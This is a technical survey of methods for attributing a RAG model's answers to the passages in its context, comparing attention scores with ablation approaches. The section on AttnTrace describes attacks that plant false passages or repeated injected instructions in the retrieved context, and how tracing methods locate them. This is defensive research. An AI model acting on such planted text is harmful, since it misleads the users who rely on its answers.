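1. For each answer token, average the attention weights over all heads in one layer just above the middle of the model, and keep the two prompt tokens with the highest averages.
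2. Combine the tokens kept for every word in the chosen part of the answer, adding up their scores.
3. Discard isolated tokens, since models often put a lot of attention on punctuation or on the first token for no useful reason.
4. Choose the source with the highest total.

This basic version has a weakness because a model writes from left to right. For example, an answer might read "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively." When the model writes "one", it hasn't yet written the year, so its attention may not distinguish the 2012 report from the 2013 report. Ding and colleagues therefore also use dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. For "one", the parser finds the verb "earned" and the words that depend on it, leaves out the parallel items "two million dollars" and "2013", and adds the attention from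 the remaining words.

QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN are question-answering datasets in which annotators marked the source of each answer span. With Qwen2-7B, parsing raised accuracy from 79.4% to 93.3% on QuoteSum and from 70.9% to 84.6% on VERI-GRAN. Using the attention from every word in the sentence achieved much of this gain without a parser, with accuracy of 92.5% on QuoteSum and 79.9% on VERI-GRAN.

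These figures measure agreement with human-marked evidence. Ding and colleagues also had the models write their own answers, removed the top-ranked source, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the words that depended on the context (the top-1 drop). For comparison, they used leave-one-out (LOO), removing each source in turn and recording the largest fall, which is the highest possible top-1 drop. The table shows results for each model's own answers, scored with that model's attention.

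| Model and dataset | Random source | Attention | Attention with parsing | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, QuoteSum | 0.81 | 4.08 | 6.17 | 6.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, QuoteSum | 1.09 | 5.96 | 8.13 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2-7B, VERI-GRAN | 0.13 | 2.39 | 3.48 | 4.03 |
| Llama-2-7B, VERI-GRAN | 0.30 | 4.51 | 5.76 | 6.60 |

With parsing, attention achieved 96% of the best possible drop on QuoteSum and 86% to 87% on VERI-GRAN. Without parsing, it achieved 59% to 70%. So attention can come close to LOO on this kind of answer, but attention from the answer words alone is not enough to do so, even with favourable wording. The method used no learned head weights and instead averaged all the heads of one layer, which the researchers chose on validation data.

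Ding and colleagues also used Llama-2's attention to find the sources of Qwen2's answers. The drop on QuoteSum was 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own attention, and the other combinations were just as close. Llama-2's attention contains no information about how Qwen2 produced its answer, so the method must be matching the answer to text that resembles it. When an answer is copied, that text is usually also its cause, so corroborative and contributive attribution give the same result. An attention score can then predict ablation effects without tracking the model's computation. With reworded answers, the match would be less obvious, and the two kinds of attribution might give different results.

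Ding and colleagues acknowledge that both benchmarks focus on verbatim spans, and they leave more abstractive answers to future work. In the log-probability test, the models wrote new answers, which may include some rewording, but the results don't separate rewording from copying.

### ARC-JSD and the heads that carry context

Li and colleagues present their work as a study of the realistic case, in which a RAG model rephrases and combines what it retrieves. Their method, ARC-JSD, is a version of LOO. It removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's whole distribution over the next word changes at each position of the original answer, where ordinary LOO looks only at the probability of the words in that answer. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. A sentence's score is the sum over the answer's tokens:

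$$\text{JSD}(s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \text{JSD}\Big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<j}) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid C \setminus s_i, Q, r_{<j})\Big)$$

Because the divergence can't be negative, the score doesn't distinguish a sentence that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue (another dataset whose questions need several facts) with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The target was again human-marked evidence. On average, ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the annotators' choice about 10.7% more often than the baselines' top-ranked sentences did. The baselines included ContextCite but not raw attention.

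To find which parts of the model use the context, one study applied the logit lens to the output of every head and feed-forward layer, with and without the top-ranked sentence. The outputs that changed most came mainly from upper-layer heads and from feed-forward layers in the middle and upper part of the model. Masking the ten highest-ranked heads changed the answers by an average JSD of 2.23 (spread 0.12), compared with 1.53 (spread 0.76) for ten random heads. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the variation among the random sets.

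The logit lens may also favour upper layers. It treats a head's output as a prediction of the next word, which suits heads that contribute directly to the model's output. A middle-layer head that passes information to later layers may matter just as much but be hard to detect with this method.

As a cross-check, Li and colleagues also ranked layers by how much closer each one moves the model's state to the word the model finally writes. They then correlated each ranking with the average of the two. The Spearman correlations they report range from 6.65 to 8.06, but the maximum possible is 1, so the figures are probably ten times too large. Even 0.67 to 0.81 would be weak support, because two unrelated rankings would each correlate at about 0.7 with their own average. The exact baseline is hard to calculate because the comparison is restricted to the top ten layers.

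Li and colleagues' work on ARC-JSD covers both copied and reworded answers. Alongside the mosquito example, they describe a question about who founded a shipbuilding company, where removing the source sentence had its largest effects on pieces of the copied names "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre". But they didn't separate the two kinds of answer, so their averages don't show whether different heads are responsible for each. They also measured changes in the heads' outputs, not attention weights, so it's unclear whether attention weights would have identified the same sentences.

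### Words that don't depend on the article

Many words in a summary would be there whatever the article contained. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, separated these from words that depend on the article. They studied BART, an older model that processes the article with one network and generates the summary with another. For each summary token, they compared the full model's predictions with those of BART before it was trained to summarize and those of the trained summarizer without the article. Both of these were given only the summary so far.

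On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, both of these models came close to the full model's predictions for 17.6% of tokens, mostly function words and predictable names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For 69.6% of tokens, neither model came close, so the article was necessary. The other tokens fell into smaller groups, including phrases memorized in training.

Xu and Durrett then looked for the parts of the article that led the model to write the summary words that depended on it. One method was occlusion, which masks one token at a time, so it is LOO for words. The table shows four words from a summary about the 2016 London mayoral election, each with the article token that occlusion ranked highest. They checked each top-ranked token by showing the model only that token, and by masking only that token in the full article.

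| Word in summary | Top article token | Probability with no article → with only that token | Probability with full article → with that token masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Sadiq (first piece) | Khan | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The summarization model can predict "Khan" after "Sadiq" without the article. It needs the article to predict "Cameron", and the word "minister" alone is almost enough, presumably because the article refers to the prime minister. Yet masking "minister" doesn't change the prediction, probably because the rest of the article contains other clues. No single token accounts for "mayoral", which Xu and Durrett describe as drawing on a vague combination of information. If attention and word-level ablation disagree about a word like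 this, the ablation may be at fault.

Xu and Durrett's main comparison supports the same conclusion. They ranked article tokens and sentences by occlusion, by attention pooled over the heads of the last layer, and by two gradient methods. They then showed or removed the top-ranked ones and measured how well the model still predicted its own words. Integrated Gradients did best overall, and the simpler gradient method was close. Occlusion did worse than other methods when they removed more tokens, even though the test also works by removal. They conclude that removing one token at a time isn't necessarily the strongest attribution method.

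Words that don't depend on the article can also create disagreement that has nothing to do with paraphrase. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens, so words that the model would have written anyway add almost nothing to an ablation effect. Average attention counts every token equally. Suppose a summary sentence has ten tokens, of which only two depend on the context. Those two put a weight of 0.60 on passage A and 0.05 on passage B, while the other eight put 0.05 on A and 0.20 on B. The averages are

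$$\frac{2 \times 0.60 + 8 \times 0.05}{10} = 0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2 \times 0.05 + 8 \times 0.20}{10} = 0.17$$

B ranks first by attention, although removing it would hardly change the answer. An answer that is only a name or a date has fewer words that dilute the score. Ding and colleagues avoided this dilution in their log-probability test by scoring only the words that depended on the context.

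### Summarization and question answering

The ContextCite and AT2 papers both include CNN DailyMail summaries alongside question-answering datasets, and neither reports a clear gap between the two tasks. The large differences they report for average attention are between models. If rewording greatly weakened the agreement between attention and ablation, one might expect attention to do worse on summaries than on short factual answers.

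Similarities between the tasks may help explain this. For both CNN DailyMail and Natural Questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the context sentences whose removal changed the probability of a response sentence by at least a factor of two. The number was usually small, even for long contexts, so a summary sentence, like an answer, often depends on only a few context sentences.

CNN DailyMail is also a poor test of paraphrase, because much of a summary can stay close to the article. Xu and Durrett gave their summarizer one sentence of the article at a time and recorded the highest probability it assigned to each summary token. For three quarters of the tokens, that probability was at least 0.95 on CNN DailyMail and at least 0.69 on XSum. These results suggest that most CNN DailyMail tokens have an easily identifiable source or need none, though they don't prove that the model copied.

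In one randomly chosen example from the AT2 paper, an article describes a man whom a car thief left with "a fractured cheek, broken nose and cut lip", and Llama-3.1-8B's summary lists the same injuries in nearly the same words. The article gives the list twice, once in the text and once in what looks like a picture caption. For one sentence of the summary, the surrogate fitted to 256 ablations scored five of the article's sentences above a fifth of its top score. With the same cutoff relative to their own top scores, AT2 picked out six sentences, including four of those five, and average attention picked out about a dozen, including all five. This is only one article, but it shows that average attention can pick out too many sentences even when the answer is almost a copy.

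Even a clear gap between the tasks would be hard to interpret, because the size of a log-probability drop depends on how many words the response sentence contains and how hard they are to guess. In three randomly chosen examples for Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's top sentence scored 34.3 for a detailed sentence of a news summary, 1.82 for a HotpotQA answer and 0.04 for a TyDi QA answer. A method could therefore have a much bigger top-$k$ drop on summaries without choosing sources any better. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids this problem by using ranks, but the datasets also differ in the number of sources and probably in how often the text repeats itself.

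### A test that would separate wording from task

Measuring the effect of wording would require keeping the facts and the context the same. A researcher could take questions that the model can't answer without the context and whose answer appears in exactly one passage. The model would answer each question twice, once by quoting the passage and once with instructions to avoid its phrasing. The researcher would check for shared words to confirm that the second answer was worded differently, and a human or a second model would confirm that the meaning was the same.

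For both answers, the researcher would compute average attention, AT2 scores and LOO effects for every passage, then repeat the comparison with single tokens as sources. Because the two answers to a question share the same context, differences in length or repetition between datasets couldn't affect the result. The researcher would also need to score the context-dependent words separately, using Xu and Durrett's comparison with a model that doesn't see the context. Otherwise a longer paraphrase might do worse just because it contains more filler.

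If agreement with LOO fell on reworded answers for average attention but not for AT2, the attention weights would still contain the information, and the difficulty would be choosing which heads to use. If AT2 failed on reworded answers when trained on quoted ones but succeeded when trained on reworded ones, the heads that matter for paraphrasing would differ from those that matter for quoting. If AT2 did worse on reworded answers regardless of its training answers, a weighted sum of attention from the answer to the source would be missing something that paraphrasing requires but copying doesn't. If only token-level agreement fell, paraphrasing would matter for highlighting words but hardly at all for finding the right passage.

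## Answers built from several documents

Some answers need facts from several passages. If a user asks which bridges an engineer designed, and each passage names one of them, removing a passage mostly affects whether the answer includes that bridge, so the effects of separate removals roughly add up. A two-step question, such as where the engineer who designed a certain bridge was born, works differently. If a notice names the engineer, Elena Rossi, and a biography of Rossi gives the birthplace, Turin, the model needs the notice to identify the engineer and the biography to find the birthplace.

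### Passages that are only useful together

The probabilities below are invented, and all the other passages stay in place throughout.

| Passages present | Probability of "Turin" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and biography | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Biography only | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Notice only | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| Neither | 0.03 | −3.51 |

Leave-one-out (LOO) gives the notice a drop of 2.89 and the biography a drop of 3.11, so each gets credit for nearly the whole answer. The two drops add up to 6.00, but removing both passages lowers the log-probability by only 3.40. The difference is the interaction between the passages:

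$$I_{NB} = \Delta_{NB} - \Delta_N - \Delta_B = 3.40 - 2.89 - 3.11 = -2.60$$

The interaction is negative when passages need each other and positive when they are redundant. It is zero when their effects add up.

No additive score can reproduce all four log-probabilities. If the effects were additive, the log-probabilities for "both" and "neither" would have the same sum as those for the two single passages, but the sums are −3.62 and −6.22. The best-fitting linear surrogate scores the notice at 1.59 and the biography at 1.81, about half their LOO effects, and misses each of the four log-probabilities by 0.65. For the full context, it predicts a probability of 0.47, while the actual probability is 0.90. Average attention and AT2 have the same limit because they also score a group of passages by adding its members' scores.

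The usual measures of agreement can miss this failure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares only rankings, so the surrogate would get a perfect score for ranking the four combinations correctly. But the ranking can also be wrong when two separate pairs of passages support the answer. Suppose the context also contains a plaque saying that the winner of a certain medal designed the bridge, and a news item giving the medal winner's birthplace. The notice and biography are enough to answer the question, and so are the plaque and news item, but the notice and plaque are not, and neither are the biography and news item. Each passage appears once in the two sufficient pairs and once in the two insufficient pairs, so the additive scores of each set have the same total. An additive score therefore can't rank both sufficient pairs above both insufficient ones.

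The top-$k$ drop has a different weakness, since a method can score well by finding either passage alone. Removing just the notice produces 85% of the largest possible drop. AT2's good top-5 drops on HotpotQA therefore don't show that it found both passages when a question needed both.

Attention probably favours the biography, because it contains the word "Turin" and heads that look up the answer should attend to that word as the model writes. The notice may have its effect earlier, when the model reads the biography or the question and works out which person matters. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) provides some evidence that attention does worse as the number of steps grows. It used an attention head to attribute HotpotQA answers. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 score of the attributions fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.51 on two-step and 0.43 on five-step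 questions. For Vicuna, another open model, it fell from 0.57 to 0.47 and 0.36. The numbers of questions were uneven, especially above two steps, and the decline wasn't steady. The paper suggests using multi-step examples to choose the head.

### Single and joint removals on real questions

Questions designed to need two passages often depend mainly on one. In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-out (LOO) ablations on 7,384 HotpotQA questions, removing each question's 20 passages one at a time. For 5,288 of the questions, only one of the two supporting passages contained the answer, and the other linked the question to it. Removing the passage with the answer lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 6.05 on average, compared with 0.16 for the linking passage.

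This is probably because the rest of the context often reveals the answer. If a context contains only one biography of an engineer, a model can guess that the question is about that person. The clean pattern in the Rossi example may therefore be fairly rare on HotpotQA, and an average over the dataset would barely reflect how attention behaves in such cases.

Hoffer and colleagues also tested scores derived from attention. In their model, an encoder processes each passage separately, and a decoder attends to the encoded passages as it generates text. They appended 64 trained tokens to the question and compared the decoder's attention queries at those tokens with the contents of each passage. The score uses the same dot products as attention, but it sums each query's largest dot product in the passage instead of applying a softmax over all tokens.

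These scores were useful for finding passages that mattered. Removing the top-ranked passage lowered the log-probability by 1.43 on average, compared with 0.80 for the second, 0.41 for the third and 0.07 for those ranked sixth to tenth. But the scores were no better than chance for identifying which of the two supporting passages mattered more. When the system had retrieved both, the higher-scoring passage had the larger LOO effect in only 47.3% of cases.

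Among passages that annotators had marked as supporting, the average effect rose from 2.06 for those ranked first to 3.54 for those ranked 11th to 20th. The decoder therefore seems to rely more on supporting passages with low ranks, although Hoffer and colleagues interpret the result to mean that it relies on them less.

This is weak evidence against ordinary attention. The training target for the 64 tokens treated both supporting passages as equally correct, so it didn't train the scores to rank the more important one first. The encoder also processes each passage separately, so unlike in a standard language model, information from one passage can't affect how another is represented before the decoder reads them. Finally, the ablations measured the probability of the correct answer, which isn't always the answer the model would have given.

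In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed supporting passages singly and together on 51 HotpotQA questions. With Qwen-3 8B, removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205, removing the second by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects, which is the pattern for redundant passages and the reverse of the Rossi example. On 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both led to a wrong answer. Each passage was therefore enough without the other on these questions, although Jain and Vedam call the passages complementary.

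Removing both passages lowered F1 more than removing either one alone on only 19.6% of the questions. Both passages may have been necessary for some of the other questions, but F1 can't identify those without a closer look at the single removals. F1 can't fall below zero, so if removing one passage already makes the answer completely wrong, removing the other as well can't lower the score. Log-probabilities would be more informative. The study didn't test attention scores.

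A surrogate model can also include interactions directly. For the Rossi question it needs only one extra term, which counts when both passages are present:

$$f(v) = -3.51 + 0.29\,v_N + 0.51\,v_B + 2.60\,v_N v_B$$

This reproduces all four log-probabilities. Dozens of sentences form far too many groups to test them all, so Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed *SPEX* to search for the few that matter. They tested it on film reviews, HotpotQA sentences, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and addition. On long inputs, their surrogate predicted the output under random masks up to 20% better than additive methods did. This roughly indicates how much additive scores miss, although the gain comes from all kinds of interaction, including redundancy. They compared SPEX with several ablation-based methods but not with attention scores.

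### Influence through the model's own sentences

A model that reasons in steps might first write "Elena Rossi designed the bridge" and then "Rossi was born in Turin". By the second sentence, it can get the engineer's name from its own earlier text, so it has little need to attend to the notice again. Attention from the final sentence to the notice would then be low, even though the answer depends on the notice.

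Ablation can also miss the notice's contribution. To score one sentence of a response, researchers usually keep the earlier sentences in the prompt. Removing the notice then leaves "Turin" about as probable as before, because "Elena Rossi designed the bridge" is still there. Attention and LOO would both give the notice a low score for the final sentence, even though the name came from it. Scoring the whole response solves this for ablation, because removing the notice makes the first sentence much less probable.

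Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address the problem with a method called CAGE. It has three steps:

1. Use any existing method to score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the response, on each sentence the model wrote.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores leading into each written sentence add up to 1.
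3. For each path from a prompt sentence to the final answer, multiply the scores along the path, then add up all the paths.

If $A$ is the table of rescaled scores, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose the model's first sentence gets a share of 0.9 from the notice and 0.1 from the biography. Its second sentence gets 0.05 from the notice, 0.45 from the biography and 0.50 from the first sentence. For the second sentence, direct attribution gives the biography nine times as much credit as the notice. CAGE gives the notice $0.05 + 0.50 \times 0.9 = 0.50$ and the biography $0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.1 = 0.50$.

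Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on three datasets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Facts, the model has to list three of nine claims from its prompt, and the method has to explain two of them. Math contains arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. MorehopQA contains questions that require finding facts in a long context and reasoning about them, such as counting the letters in a film director's first name.

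The main faithfulness metrics, RISE and its variant MAS, remove prompt sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and plot how the probability of the original output falls. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the most important sentences were removed first. CAGE improved on direct attribution in every comparison, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math.

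On Math, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Coverage is the fraction of the relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. This measure suits CAGE because the answer to a word problem usually depends on every relevant sentence, and direct attribution tends to miss the ones the model used early.

Attention appeared among the base methods only when multiplied by Integrated Gradients. The table compares that combination with single-sentence ablation on MorehopQA, using RISE.

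| Base method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Single-sentence ablation | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Tracing indirect influence improved the attention-based scores, but they remained worse than direct ablation without tracing. Integrated Gradients alone did about as badly, so the poor results may not be specific to attention. The metric is also based on removal, which favours ablation. AT2 can already score a model's own reasoning as a source, so it would be a natural base method for CAGE. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with AT2 or ContextCite.

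CAGE can restore credit to the notice, but it still gives each source a single final score, which can't show that the notice is useless without the biography. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that reason about images, tracing both direct contributions from the input and indirect ones through the reasoning text.

### Many passages that push the same answer

When several passages support the same answer, attention has to be shared among them. *AttnTrace* studies this in security cases, where an attacker plants several texts in the context and each can produce the answer the attacker wants. It derives an upper limit on the largest attention weight that any of $m$ such tokens can receive in one head:

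$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\,\lambda_{\max}/d}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how much the keys of the $m$ tokens differ. If the keys are identical, the limit is $1/m$. In an experiment on HotpotQA, the largest weight did fall as the number of planted passages rose.

Within one attention head, the ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on their keys and the query, so an extra copy of a passage lowers all the other weights by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Averaging over heads, however, can make the ranking worse. A head that would put 0.80 on a single planted passage might put only 0.16 on each of five, while unrelated heads put as much weight as before on some long, irrelevant passage. The irrelevant passage can then rank above each planted one in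 the average.

*AttnTrace* modifies average attention per token in two ways. First, it averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each text, because attention tends to collect on a few tokens such as full stops. Second, it computes attention scores within 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the texts, and averages them, so that each planted text competes with fewer others. The subsets resemble ContextCite's random ablations, but *AttnTrace* measures attention within each subset rather than the change in the answer's probability.

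The three main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. In two of them, the attacker added five false passages per question to the database, and the system retrieved 50 texts. In the third, the attacker inserted an instruction five times into a context of about 11,000 words. Each method selected five texts, and the table shows the fraction that the attacker had planted. TracLLM is a slower method that combines several kinds of ablation.

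| Method | HotpotQA, false passages | Natural Questions, false passages | MuSiQue, inserted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average attention | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| *AttnTrace* | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

LOO does badly because each planted text is redundant. Average attention requires no ablations and does about as well as ContextCite. AT2 does better than average attention on inserted instructions but worse on false passages, perhaps because different heads matter for different tasks. On HotpotQA, the full method took about 8 seconds per answer, compared with 170 for ContextCite.

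These tests check whether a method finds the text that the attacker planted, without measuring the effect of removing it, so a planted passage would count as correct even if the model ignored it. A separate experiment came closer to an ablation test by removing the five selected texts and having the model answer again. With three planted texts, removal reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1% on MuSiQue and from 49% to 4% on Natural Questions. The selected group therefore usually contained the cause, but the experiment didn't test the scores of individual texts or the other methods.

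Llama-3.1-8B's attention was also almost as good at identifying the planted texts behind GPT-5's answers as those behind Llama's own, with a recall on MuSiQue of 0.92 compared with 0.93. The scores must reflect the texts rather than the answering model's computation, as they did when Ding and colleagues traced Qwen2's answers with Llama-2's attention.

One experiment comes closer to the Rossi question. The attacker planted two texts meant to work together, one that attributed the true fact to Wikipedia and a false one to an entertainment magazine, and another that told the model to trust the magazine. *AttnTrace* found 99% of these texts and TracLLM found 91%. These results are encouraging, but both texts contained the user's question word for word, which probably made them easy to find by attention. The comparison also left out LOO, which should do well when both texts are necessary, and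 included no test of whether they were.

Ordinary retrieved documents also have combined effects that removing one document at a time does not reveal. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with about nine documents each. When all the documents opposed the model's initial answer, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 69.8% of questions if the documents were paraphrases of one document and on 62.9% if the documents were distinct. Removing one paraphrase would probably reveal little of their combined influence.

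Naphade then asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, and compared its choice with the one LOO identified. The two choices matched on only 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for a random choice among nine documents. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because supplying all the documents shifted this model's probability of "yes" by only 0.0074 on average. If most effects are that small, which document has the largest effect may be nearly arbitrary. The study didn't examine attention, so it doesn't show whether attention would match LOO more or less often than the model's stated choice did.

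Adding more documents tends to reduce the effect of each one. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built contexts containing two documents that supported different correct answers and others that were on topic but contained no answer. Leave-one-out (LOO) ablation separated the two useful documents from the rest with an AUROC of 0.876 in contexts of 3 documents and 0.824 in contexts of 24. Keyword overlap with the question was no better than chance in the shorter contexts.

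They also estimated that the share of documents with a noticeable effect is proportional to the number of documents to the power −0.68, so doubling the number cuts the share by about 38%. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe this as a dilution of attention, but they measured changes in log-probability, not attention weights. The effect resembles the spreading in *AttnTrace*, and it would be useful to know whether the two occur on the same questions.

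### Testing attention on pairs of passages

To determine how attention scores treat jointly necessary passages, researchers would need to ablate pairs of passages on multi-step questions and compute attention scores for the same answers. With 20 passages, each question would need 211 runs: one with the full context, 20 with a single passage removed and 190 with a pair removed. Five hundred questions would need about 105,000 runs, fewer than Hoffer and colleagues used for LOO. Testing larger groups is also becoming more practical. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that finds interactions with a tenth of the model runs that SPEX needs.

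The researcher would first have to find questions that can't be answered without both passages, since HotpotQA's labels don't guarantee this. The model should fail without the context and fail when either passage is missing. The researcher would then test whether average attention and AT2 rank both passages near the top, or only the one that contains the answer.

A harder test would be whether attention scores can predict the interaction between passages. Adding up the scores from the answer to each passage can't do this. But a language model also computes attention between passages, and strong attention from Rossi's biography to the notice might indicate that the answer depends on the two in combination. Since a token can attend only to earlier text, the researcher should run each question with the passages in both orders.

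The model should also answer each question directly and in steps. For stepwise answers, the ablations should score the whole response, so that the model can't use its own first sentence to replace information from a removed passage. If AT2 missed the notice in stepwise answers but found it once CAGE traced AT2's scores through the response, the problem would be that the information reached the answer indirectly, through generated text. If AT2 also missed the notice in direct answers, the information would have to pass through the question or from one passage to the other inside the network, which attention from the answer doesn't capture.

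## Answers the model already knew

The experiments on several documents need questions that the model can't answer without retrieved passages. RAG users also ask about facts the model learned in training, and the retriever fetches passages for those questions too. Suppose the bridge in the earlier example is famous. The model gives the right year a probability of 0.98 with the notice in its prompt and 0.96 without it. The leave-one-out (LOO) drop is 0.02, compared with 3.1 for the obscure bridge. But the notice contains the same words for both bridges, and a head that copies dates may attend to it just as strongly.

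Attention may give a false positive here, because the answer may have come from parametric memory. Or the model may have taken the date from the notice, and ablation misses this because memory supplies the date once the notice is gone. In both cases, LOO correctly predicts what happens when someone removes the notice. The two explanations differ on whether the model used the notice when it was present.

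### Passages that the model reads but doesn't need

The scale on which researchers measure the effect may cause part of the mismatch. Suppose the answer's logit is −3 without the notice or memory, and each of them adds 6.

| Bridge | Probability without notice | Probability with notice | Log-probability drop | Logit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 6 |
| Famous | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.05 | 6 |

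The notice affects the logit equally in both rows, but its log-probability drop is about 60 times smaller for the famous bridge. ContextCite and AT2 fit logits, so they would avoid this problem.

Logits don't help if the model uses its memory mainly when the context lacks the answer. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, found signs that models do this. They took 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and had GPT-4 write a short context for each that contained the answer once. They measured how much information the attention layers of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, carried to the last token of the prompt.

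When the context was present, its answer word contributed more than the subject of the question did, by 7.1 to 5.6 in Llama-2 and 20.9 to 10.7 in Phi-2. (These figures average the largest contributions and aren't attention weights, so they can exceed 1.) Without the context, the subject's contribution rose to 9.0 in Llama-2 and 72.6 in Phi-2. The models therefore seem to have relied less on recalling facts about the subject when the context contained the answer. This is fairly direct evidence that heads attend to a passage that states a known fact, but Wadhwa and colleagues didn't compare attention with the effect of removing that passage.

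*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between heads that retrieve information from the context and heads that store knowledge about entities. If different heads do these jobs, both kinds could be active on the same question.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer came from memory or context. Each training prompt left only one possible source. They deleted a name from the passage if the model already knew it and kept it otherwise. On new examples of this kind, the best probes for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96.

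When the passage and the model's memory were each sufficient to answer the question, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe classified 92% as coming from memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. These results favour the view that models use passages they don't need. But the probe's accuracy fell to about 72% when an unrelated passage contained the answer, so it may partly detect the answer's words in the context. The 87.1% could be too high for the same reason.

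Removing the relevant passage also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Sitao Cheng and colleagues in which six models failed over 60% of the time to use an answer they had memorized when the prompt contained an unrelated passage. A passage can therefore have a large LOO effect even when the model has memorized the answer, if the remaining passages are irrelevant and make the model less likely to use its memory. Removing the whole context could give a different result.

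### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

The most direct study of this problem is *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, which Trinh, Zhu and Szyller published in July 2026. They controlled what the models had learned by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with no context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

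They then built a set of 1,987 questions, each with six segments of context. Three came from the fine-tuning documents and counted as known, and three came from other documents and counted as new. GPT-4o selected the most relevant candidates and joined the six segments in random order into one smooth text.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. A piece's score is either twice the effect of removing it or the effect of using it as the only context, whichever is larger. TokenShapley compares the hidden states of answer tokens with those of context tokens and divides credit among the nearest context tokens. The study did not test any attention score, so its results apply only indirectly to attention.

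To compare each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list. With their main setting, it is

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{d \ge 1} 0.5^{d}\; \frac{\left|\text{top}_d(\text{before}) \cap \text{top}_d(\text{after})\right|}{d}$$

Half of the maximum score depends on whether the top segment stays the same.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
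|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.31 on average, so these figures reflect less agreement than they seem to. For some of the methods, the segment rankings before and after fine-tuning were almost unrelated.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful ranking should stay the same, because a segment that contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact. This is true if contributing means supporting the answer, which is closer to corroborative attribution. If the model stops using a segment once it knows the fact, a contributive score should fall. The study also had no control model fine-tuned on unrelated documents, which would have shown how much rankings change for other reasons.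 If a model chose different answers before and after fine-tuning, the two rankings would explain different answers.

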